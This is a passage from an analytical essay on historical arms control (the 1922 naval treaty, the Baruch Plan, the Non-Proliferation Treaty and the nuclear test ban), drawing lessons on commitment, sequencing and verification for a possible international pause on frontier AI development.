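Hughes publicly named the American ships to be scrapped before he named any other country's. The United States was giving up the most tonnage, including 15 new ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million. A government that changed its mind after scrapping a ship would have to build a replacement from scratch. An AI company that stops training new models still has its chips and existing models, so a leading power in AI would find it harder to make an opening sacrifice that it could not quickly reverse.

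The American government also stood to gain if the offer failed. President Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others refused and wanted a race, "the United States is going to go to it". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not expect Britain or Japan to accept. Maurer argues that Harding's administration designed the proposal largely for domestic purposes, because a foreign refusal would help it persuade Congress to pay for the fleet. Japan therefore faced a leading power that had made a generous offer and had 15 large ships under construction in case the offer was refused.

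Japan objected to the ratio. Its navy wanted 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans offered 60. The historian Sadao Asada, also in Goldstein and Maurer, explains that Japanese planners believed an American fleet would need a superiority of at least three to two (1.5 to 1) to cross the Pacific and win. The American superiority would be 1.43 to 1 if Japan had 70 percent, just below that threshold, but 1.67 to 1 if Japan had 60 percent.

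A limit on bases resolved the dispute. Under Article XIX of the treaty, the United States could not build new fortifications or expand its naval facilities in the Philippines, Guam and most of its other Pacific islands. Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. A fleet operating far from a well-equipped base loses much of its strength, so the clause made the American advantage in ships harder to use near Japan. Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, thought the bases mattered more than a slightly higher ratio of ships.

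The United States gave up little that it was likely to use, since Congress did not want to pay for the bases either. But the concession directly addressed Japan's fear of an American attack in Japanese waters. It is also a clearer case of a leader binding itself than the postwar institutions, because it limited where American forces could operate effectively. A trailing power in AI may have no equivalent of Japan's home waters, where a smaller force is enough for defense. If a more capable system gives its owner an advantage everywhere, being held in second place would be more dangerous than it was for Japan in 1922.

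Japan made other concessions as part of the settlement. Its alliance with Britain ended, and a promise by four powers to consult one another took its place. In related agreements, Japan returned the province of Shantung to Chinese political control and agreed to withdraw its troops from Siberia. Buckley considers these political arrangements essential to the treaty's success and blames later American governments for seeking naval limits without them.

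### Judging compliance without inspectors

Battleships were easy to count. They took years to build in a few large shipyards, and the treaty named every one that each country could keep. It also set out how to destroy the rest. Within six months of the treaty's taking effect, countries had to make most of the condemned ships unfit for combat, for example by removing their guns and ammunition. Within eighteen months, they had to sink the ships, break them up or convert them into targets.

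A government had to tell the others when it authorized each replacement ship, laid its keel and finished it, and how large the ship was. A country could begin a replacement when the old ship was 17 years old and bring the new one into service when the old one reached 20. This implies a building time of roughly three years, so a rival that noticed an illegal keel would have had time to lay down ships of its own.

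A ship's quality was much harder to judge from outside. Markle gives the example of the Japanese battleship *Nagato*, which could make 26 knots after a refit. The Americans learned this only by breaking a Japanese naval code, and then designed faster battleships of their own. Buckley lists the lack of verification among the treaty's weaknesses, though he finds that most of the serious violations came in the 1930s. Under an AI pause, a large data center would be as hard to hide as a shipyard, but its outward appearance would not show whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

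### What codebreaking did to the bargaining

American officials read Japan's diplomatic telegrams throughout the conference. The Black Chamber, a codebreaking unit run by Herbert Yardley and funded by the State Department and the army, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army. A National Security Agency history credits the unit with discovering that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were asking for.

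Markle thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the effect of the decrypts. Hughes had decided before the conference to base the ratio on existing strength, and he kept to that plan. He also had other sources. The American ambassador in Tokyo advised him on November 23 that there was no reason to make great concessions, and Kato Tomosaburo had already told reporters that Japan needed "slightly greater than sixty per cent". The decrypts made Hughes more confident that he could hold out. They also suggested that Japan cared a great deal about bases, on which he could give way.

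Codebreaking probably influenced the last few points of the ratio more than whether there would be a treaty. But it gave the United States an advantage that Japan did not know about until Yardley revealed it in a 1931 book, when Japanese opponents of naval limits were gaining ground. They already believed that Britain and the United States had coerced Japan in Washington, and now they could read that the Americans had seen Japan's instructions. A leading AI power that wanted its rival to renew a pause would run a similar risk if it used secret intelligence to get the best possible terms.

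### The competition moves to cruisers

Hughes had also wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to smaller warships and submarines. France, offended by its low allowance of battleships, refused any limit on the number of these vessels. Britain privately wanted more cruisers, and France's refusal meant it did not have to object openly. The treaty therefore capped other warships at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number.

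Navies soon treated the size limit as a design target. Britain and Japan began large cruiser programs, and the United States later joined in. Japanese planners came to see the 10,000-ton cruisers as "semi-capital ships" and planned to make up for Japan's shortage of battleships by using them, along with long-range submarines, to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. A pause that limited only the largest AI training runs could similarly give developers a reason to put money and talent into whatever methods remained legal.

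Maurer points out that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been. It was still hard to stop, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. The treaty also extended the halt on new battleships through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

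In London, the Japanese government got most of what its navy had asked for. The treaty formally limited Japan's heavy cruisers to 60 percent of the American total, but the United States promised to delay three of its own, which kept the actual ratio above 70 percent until 1936. Japan also won equality in submarines, though at 52,700 tons instead of the 78,000 that its naval staff wanted. The staff bitterly opposed the deal, and the dispute set off a series of political assassinations, beginning with a fatal attack on Prime Minister Hamaguchi in November 1930.

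Japanese forces seized Manchuria in 1931, and a navy minister who opposed the treaties then forced many of their supporters out of the service. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Only the United States, France and Britain were original parties to the 1936 successor treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Japan then built the *Yamato* class, giant battleships that the earlier treaties had prohibited.

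### A decade of restraint, or a truce until Japan objected?

On the favorable reading, the treaty prevented an expensive and dangerous race for over a decade. The arms control scholar Bruce Berkowitz argues that voters and treasuries would have stopped the race anyway. Maurer replies that Britain was ready to build at least eight new capital ships, and that most insiders expected any agreement to let the United States finish its 1916 program. With another year's work, many of the American and Japanese ships would have been too close to completion for politicians to scrap. Maurer's case is strong for Britain but weaker for the United States, because Congress might well have left part of the fleet unfinished. Even a smaller race would have produced many battleships that nobody built under the treaty.

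The less favorable reading is that the treaty held only while Japan was content with its rank. Many Japanese officers were never content with it. On the day Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio, its chief naval expert at the conference, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, shouted that "war with America starts now". He considered Japan entitled to equality as a sovereign state. Within months he was vice-chief of the naval staff, and in 1923 Japan adopted a defense policy that treated war with the United States as inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo, who had overruled him in Washington, died that August. Asada calls Tomosaburo's success a Pyrrhic victory.

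Yet the treaty outlasted Kato Tomosaburo by thirteen years, so contentment cannot be the whole explanation. In 1928 a Japanese navy committee still judged it "on the whole advantageous", because second-class rank, though unwelcome, was better for Japan than an unlimited race against much richer countries. The Depression and the conquest of Manchuria then changed Japan's politics and aims, and no ratio that the Americans would have accepted was likely to satisfy a government determined to dominate East Asia.

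The United States had meanwhile given Japan less reason to fear being without an agreement. In 1921, Japan could see from 15 half-built American ships what it would face without one. But the United States then did not build up to its treaty limits, and by 1930 Kato Kanji could claim that Japan had more than 80 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers. If a leading power in AI let its ability to resume development decay during a pause, it would weaken one of its rival's main reasons for keeping to the pause. But the more visibly it kept that ability ready, the more its rival would worry about a breakout.

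## Control of atomic energy, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its bombs if the rest of the world accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed. In 1968 the two countries, both by then heavily armed, jointly promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has since joined. The United States thus failed to establish international control while it had a monopoly on the bomb, but later established a narrower form of control together with its rival.

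### The American offer

Five consultants to the State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the most detailed American plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report because they wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson.

The consultants did not think inspections alone could keep national atomic programs peaceful. They proposed a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all work with military uses (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Countries could still run power plants, using material that the Authority had treated in a way experts wrongly believed would make it useless for bombs. The Authority would spread its own plants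 among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be far behind the others.

Ownership by the Authority makes cheating easier to recognize. When countries run their own atomic plants, inspectors have to work out what the owners intend, but if only the Authority may run them, a plant run by anyone else is a violation.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the plan at the UN, and soon regretted it. Baruch changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to put much more weight on penalties. In his speech of June 14, 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment, so Baruch wanted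 to remove the veto in atomic matters.

Baruch wanted to remove the veto because a violation would leave little time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered less than Baruch supposed, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war.

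Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after the control system and its penalties were working. Even then, Baruch made the promise subject to American "constitutional processes", which gave Congress a chance to refuse.

### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American.

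| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Checking | The authority inspects, starting with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
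| Punishment | No country can veto it | Countries punish violators under their own laws, and the veto remains |

In July, Gromyko told a committee that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote achieved nothing, and the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

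In February 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and an attempt to preserve a monopoly (UN Security Council, *Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He argued that a full system of controls would take a long time to design, so making a ban on atomic weapons wait for it would postpone the ban indefinitely. He wanted the ban at once, while work on inspection continued.

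### The order of steps as a commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how two states can fail to reach a bargain even when both would prefer it to war. One reason is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot assure the other that it will keep its promise. The problem is especially severe when a concession changes the balance of power, because the side that gains can then demand more.

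Baruch's plan was flawed because it began with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs and could continue to make more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could collect the information and then leave the process having given up little. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same point to Truman in July 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

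A numerical example shows why a promise at the end of the process might not be enough. The figures are invented and measure each side's gain compared with an arms race.

| Outcome | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides complete the agreement | 10 | 10 |
| The Soviet Union opens up and the United States keeps its bombs | −15 | 14 |

Both countries would gain 10 from the full agreement. But once the Soviet Union has opened up, the United States would gain 14 by stopping. The Soviet Union can foresee this. If it thinks the United States will finish the process with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p − 15(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.6. If it put the chance at one half, it would refuse, and both sides would get 0.

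Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret program.

Smaller steps can reduce the penalty needed to keep a country from quitting. In the example, a penalty greater than 4, such as damage to its reputation, would stop the United States from quitting halfway. If the two sides divide the exchange into ten equal steps, quitting after any Soviet move gains the United States at most 0.4 compared with finishing, so a penalty just above 0.4 is enough. The State Department tried a looser sequence in the plan that Secretary of State James Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945, which allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. However, the mandate that the UN gave its commission a month later called for separate stages, each completed successfully before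 the next began.

Some of the concessions were also hard to divide. Several American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but military planners knew so little about Soviet facilities that they struggled to choose targets. A survey would have given them much of the information they lacked, and the Soviet Union could not have taken it back. The United States faced a similar risk, since Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants acknowledged that sharing any American knowledge could speed up a rival's work on the bomb.

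Countries negotiating an AI pause would have to sort their concessions in the same way. They can shut down chips in small batches and restart them if the other side cheats, but a developer that reveals to a rival how it trains its best models cannot take that knowledge back. Revealing it early would give the rival a reason to leave the agreement.

### Would Stalin have accepted any terms?

The commitment problem assumes that the Soviet Union wanted the full agreement. If Stalin preferred having his own bomb to a world where nobody had one, the 10 in the example should be negative, and no order of steps would have persuaded him.

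Good evidence supports this view. Stalin began a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not seem to fear an arms race, thought he could catch up, and opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Historians think he put forward Gromyko's plan for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American program, without expecting the United States to accept it.

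Soviet documents discussed in historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, show a more flexible position on inspection in late 1946 but also suggest a tactical reason for it. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal on November 9. The new bodies would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov's close attention to the talks does not mean they considered agreement possible or desirable.

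Soviet officials' objections are the main evidence for a commitment problem. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should be able to keep making bombs during most of the process. Skobel'tsyn thought that any international control body would probably be American in practice. This fear was reasonable because the United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time, which also explains why the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto.

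Gromyko's recollection, forty years later, supports both explanations. He had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on building a Soviet bomb whatever the terms, which suggests that Stalin would have refused any offer. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This suggests that Stalin refused partly because he did not believe the American promise.

Stalin would probably have rejected a fairer plan too, given his early start on the bomb and his hostility to inspectors, but the United States never tested this by offering one. Baruch's sequence gave even a government that wanted international control a good reason to refuse, so the Soviet refusal showed much less about Soviet intentions than refusal of a balanced sequence would have. A leading power in AI would likewise benefit from making an offer that only a rival unwilling to accept international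 control would reject.

### Lessons for powerful technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing technologies such as AI. They conclude that fear of a new technology can lead people to seriously support ideas that would normally seem naive. The US government, for example, proposed an international body with far more power over its members than the UN had. But this support was fragile. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromises, and other officials changed their minds as relations with Moscow worsened or as American bombs improved.

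Secrecy made good decisions harder. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one, and surprised most American intelligence and military planners. A government that overestimates its lead will see little reason to make concessions while it still has something to trade.

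Zaidi and Dafoe also emphasize a conflict between transparency and security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analyzed. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They judge that the talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been sufficient, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have saved them. The changes they think might have helped include a Soviet Union content with junior status, less conflict over Europe and Asia, and equal military strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

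The Baruch Plan is a single case, and there are fewer sources on Soviet decisions than on American ones. Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in several ways. Private companies lead AI development, and governments can observe nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than progress in AI. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so two AI powers would find it harder to settle for equality. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers mostly treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning.

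### A weaker agency, founded in 1957

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, as the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts. Britain tested its first atomic bomb that year, and by then no country had a monopoly on nuclear weapons to surrender. In 1953, President Eisenhower instead proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

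Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, negotiated the agency's statute in Washington in 1956. According to the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, said that the American priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programs. This goal was much less ambitious than Baruch's plan and did not require either superpower to give up any bombs.

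The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks meant to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It does not own the world's uranium mines or run its reactors. Its work promoting nuclear technology can conflict with its safeguards, since a country that receives help with reactors also gains skills it could use in a weapons program.

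### Why two rivals cooperated

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common explanations for it. One is that the treaty is a cartel, in which the states that have the bomb keep others from getting it, and the other is that it is a grand bargain, in which countries without the bomb agree not to acquire it in return for benefits.

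In their model, most countries prefer a world where nobody else gets the bomb to one where everybody does, so they give it up voluntarily if they expect others to. A few still want it, and the superpowers must coerce them, which is feasible only if the group is small. If coercing one country takes one unit of resources and each superpower will commit up to five, together they can coerce ten holdouts but not forty. The grand bargain keeps the number of holdouts low enough for the superpowers' cartel to coerce them.

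Each superpower also needed the other's help. If the United States threatened to cut off an ally that was building a bomb, the Soviet Union could offer that ally protection and win it over. If both refused to help, the country had no other superpower to rely on, and neither superpower lost influence to the other by enforcing the rules. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers partly hid it and other states bore some of its costs.

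The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s each still saw advantages in letting some friends have nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both then became much more difficult allies. This experience left both superpowers more willing to make sacrifices to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

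Coe and Vaynman support their account with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with allies was the main reason the superpowers changed course. In his review, he argues that they did so because each could now destroy the other and needed to stabilize Europe. The Soviet Union worried most about a West German bomb. One Soviet diplomat said the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension by comparison.

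Later Soviet conduct fits Nuti's argument. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's nuclear test in 1974. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's program after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, because it wanted Pakistan's help. Both superpowers enforced the rules less strictly when other interests were more urgent. Roehrlich also asks how their earlier cooperation on creating the IAEA and on the partial test ban of 1963 fits a theory that dates the change to the mid-1960s.

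Both explanations hold that cooperation came after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and that it came from a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. These points matter most for hegemonic stability theory, and they support Snidal's argument that a small group can provide a public good without a hegemon, though here the group had to include the hegemon's main enemy.

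### What other countries received and who pays

*The Nuclear Club* explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and that in return they were to work toward reducing and eventually eliminating their arsenals. France and China did not join until 1992. The treaty gave the other members a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers also offered some of their allies and clients separate rewards for signing, and threatened others.

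They also controlled much of the technology that a weapons program needed. Gheorghe (2019) finds in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that fewer countries can get what they need when nuclear suppliers act as a cartel, and that competition between great powers makes such a cartel harder to maintain. The leading suppliers of advanced AI chips could make a similar arrangement, but it would restrain the rest of the world more than the suppliers.

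Inspections cost little compared with an arms race. In the early 2020s the IAEA spent roughly 150 million euros a year from its regular budget on safeguards. The United States paid about a quarter of that budget, so it contributed around 40 million euros to safeguards. Members share the cost by a formula based largely on national income, so the richest country pays the most. The inspectors still work for the agency rather than for its largest contributor.

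These figures leave out most of the money and effort the United States puts into preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It also protects allies that might otherwise build a bomb, and it uses money and goodwill to pressure other governments. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the advantages behind its past success are shrinking, so it will have to "pay more" for such deals in future.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States secured its indefinite extension, although a large majority of members had doubts. *A subtle call to greatness* notes that the two Cold War superpowers together had been unable to secure such an extension. A dominant state therefore strengthened the regime, but two rivals had built it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*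 (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the regime.

### Inspections for everybody else

The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 but had a large arsenal by 1968. It no longer had to fear that an agreement would lock it into an inferior position, and it had as much reason as the United States to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, with members from many countries, also made inspection look less like American spying.

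Neither superpower became much more willing to let international inspectors control its own weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but it does not require this of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, partly to answer complaints that inspection would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage, but he excluded facilities with national security significance. The Soviet Union made a more limited offer in 1982.

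The superpowers thus avoided the hardest part of the 1946 negotiations. They did not have to open their weapons programs or decide who would disarm first, because neither disarmed. When they limited some of their missiles in 1972, they relied mainly on their own satellites to check compliance.

A US–China agreement to keep other countries from developing frontier AI could follow the model of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both powers might find it attractive. A pause would also have to stop the two powers' own development, and the NPT never stopped the American and Soviet nuclear programs. Proposals for the United States and China to run verification jointly therefore have to settle which steps come first, the question on which Baruch and Gromyko failed to agree. Satellite images of data centers would also help with verification much less than images of missile sites did in 1972.

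## The nuclear test ban and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the tests that countries use to develop new warheads. It therefore restricts the nuclear powers themselves, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty hardly did. The United States had carried out more nuclear tests than all other countries combined. It has since paid the largest share of the cost of the network that detects new tests, but it has never ratified the treaty.

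### Why the United States could afford to stop

The totals below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The US Department of Energy now gives an American total of 1,054, because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain.

| Country | Nuclear tests | Last known test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
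| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons before there was a treaty banning tests. In 1992 Congress passed a law establishing a moratorium on American tests, according to a Congressional Research Service report reposted by beSpacific. President Clinton kept the moratorium in place even after China tested in 1993.

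After a thousand tests, American scientists knew their warheads well. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded that the United States could remain confident in its existing designs without further nuclear tests. The government also paid for a substitute for testing, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which cost about $4.5 billion a year in the 1990s. The program uses supercomputers, powerful lasers and "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists check the computer models against the old test results.

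Clinton also said that the United States would keep the ability to resume testing and might leave the treaty if it lost confidence in a vital warhead. The leader's loss from halting, L in the earlier inequality, was therefore small. The leader in AI would probably lose much more from a halt in development, because today's best models are not finished products in the way that American warheads were by 1992.

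### The complaint that a ban locks in a lead

China had objected to an earlier test ban on these grounds. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground, and the Chinese government called their treaty an attempt to consolidate a nuclear monopoly. China tested its first bomb the following year. In the 1990s it defended its continued testing by pointing out how few tests it had conducted, about one for every 23 by the United States.

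India made the most direct objection to the 1996 treaty. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, argued that a ban on explosions would let countries with advanced laboratories go on improving their weapons by other means, while denying other countries the usual way to do so. India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. India conducted its next tests in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

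China joined the negotiations but finished a series of tests before it signed. It conducted seven between October 1993 and July 1996, almost a sixth of its total, and outside analysts think it used them to develop smaller warheads for new missiles. It announced a moratorium after the last test and signed the treaty eight weeks later. France conducted six tests in 1995 and early 1996. An announced date for an AI pause could start a similar rush, as each developer tried to complete one more large training run.

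The test ban froze the gap in test experience between the United States and China. In 2025, experts said that new American tests would prompt other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up (Losey, 2025), which implies that the ban still protects an American advantage. But the ban left China free to narrow the gap in weapons by building more warheads of the types it had already tested. By 2025 China had about 600 warheads, far more than when it signed the treaty. A pause that stopped all progress in frontier AI would leave the trailing power less room to catch up in this way. If the pause allowed research on small models, it might give the advantage to whichever side had learned most from large ones.

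### Four ways to detect an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs the monitoring network, although the treaty is not in force. Until it is, the organization legally exists only as a preparatory commission. The treaty calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 of the stations met the technical requirements, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

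| Technology | What it detects | Stations certified | Stations planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

The first three methods can locate an explosion within hours. They can't always establish that it was nuclear, since a large chemical explosion also shakes the ground. Radioactive particles or gases can confirm that it was, if enough escape and the wind carries them to a station.

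North Korea's six nuclear explosions are the only real tests the system has had since 1998, and the network detected all of them. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, about one-twentieth that of the Nagasaki bomb. The network was just over half complete, but more than 20 seismic stations registered the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. After the 2013 test, xenon took almost eight weeks to reach a detector in Japan. The 2017 explosion was easy to detect because it was as strong as a magnitude 6 earthquake.

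The organization's 2026 budget is about $139 million, counting a euro as a dollar. Under the treaty text reproduced by zakonpravo.kz, members divide the cost according to the United Nations scale of assessments and can lose their vote if they fall into arrears. The American share is about 22 percent, or $31 million, and China, the United States' strongest rival, now pays almost as much, at about 20 percent. By the end of 2025 the organization had collected roughly 84 percent of that year's dues, down from about 95 percent a year earlier.

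The network sends its data to a center in Vienna, which gives member states access to both the raw measurements and its own analysis (CTBTO, 2025). China can therefore check for itself what a station in Nevada or Kazakhstan recorded. It also hosts stations, one of which the CTBTO certified in 2025. This arrangement largely removes Keohane's used-car problem, because the weaker party doesn't depend on the stronger one's summary.

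### Why proving compliance is usually dangerous

Arms control is rare, and fear of cheating is only part of the reason. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries refuse because inspectors who can prove that a base holds no banned weapons will also learn how to attack it.

Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A secret effort succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the other country detects it with probability τ. Keeping the deal is worth at most S to the country that is tempted to cheat. A successful effort would be worth G, compared with having no deal, and each attempt costs k. Leaving out the model's discount for later gains, a deal without inspectors can hold only if

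[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the other country ends the deal if it detects the effort or the new weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented figures of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the gain is 5, and τ must be at least 0.375.

Suppose spies and satellites provide a τ of only 0.2. Inspectors could raise it, but they would also see other military secrets. If inspections that raised τ above 0.3 revealed so much that the watching country would rather attack than keep the deal, no amount of inspection would satisfy both sides. A better sensor outside the inspected country could solve the problem by raising τ to 0.5 without exposing anything else.

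Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had ended its weapons programs by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had in fact penetrated the inspection teams. By contrast, the naval powers of 1922 could count one another's battleships without inspectors. American officials devised a sensor for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

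The paper does not discuss test bans, but their history fits its argument well. In the early 1960s the United States insisted on at least seven inspections a year to check for underground tests. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three. The 1963 treaty therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. By the 1990s, better seismology had made a ban on underground tests practical too. A seismometer hundreds of kilometers from a test site can detect an explosion without revealing the bomb's design.

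The negotiators still wanted inspections for doubtful cases, but they limited what inspectors could see. An inspection can cover at most 1,000 square kilometers, and the host can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to a test. China worried that other countries would use intelligence from spies to demand inspections, so it obtained a rule that at least 30 members of the organization's Executive Council must approve each inspection. The council will have 51 members from different regions, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026).

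An AI pause would have a harder version of this problem. A country cannot stop the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion at its border, but a data center looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing. Finding out what it is computing may require access to the chips or the software, which could expose a company's secrets. A device like the missile sensor, which detects one fact and reveals nothing else, would help more than additional inspectors, though both sides would still have to trust whoever built it.

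### A leader that pays but does not ratify

Clinton signed the treaty on September 24, 1996, the day it opened for signature. Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected this one, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that the simulation program was still unproven. The United States had the world's best substitute for testing, but the Senate was not confident enough in it to give up testing permanently.

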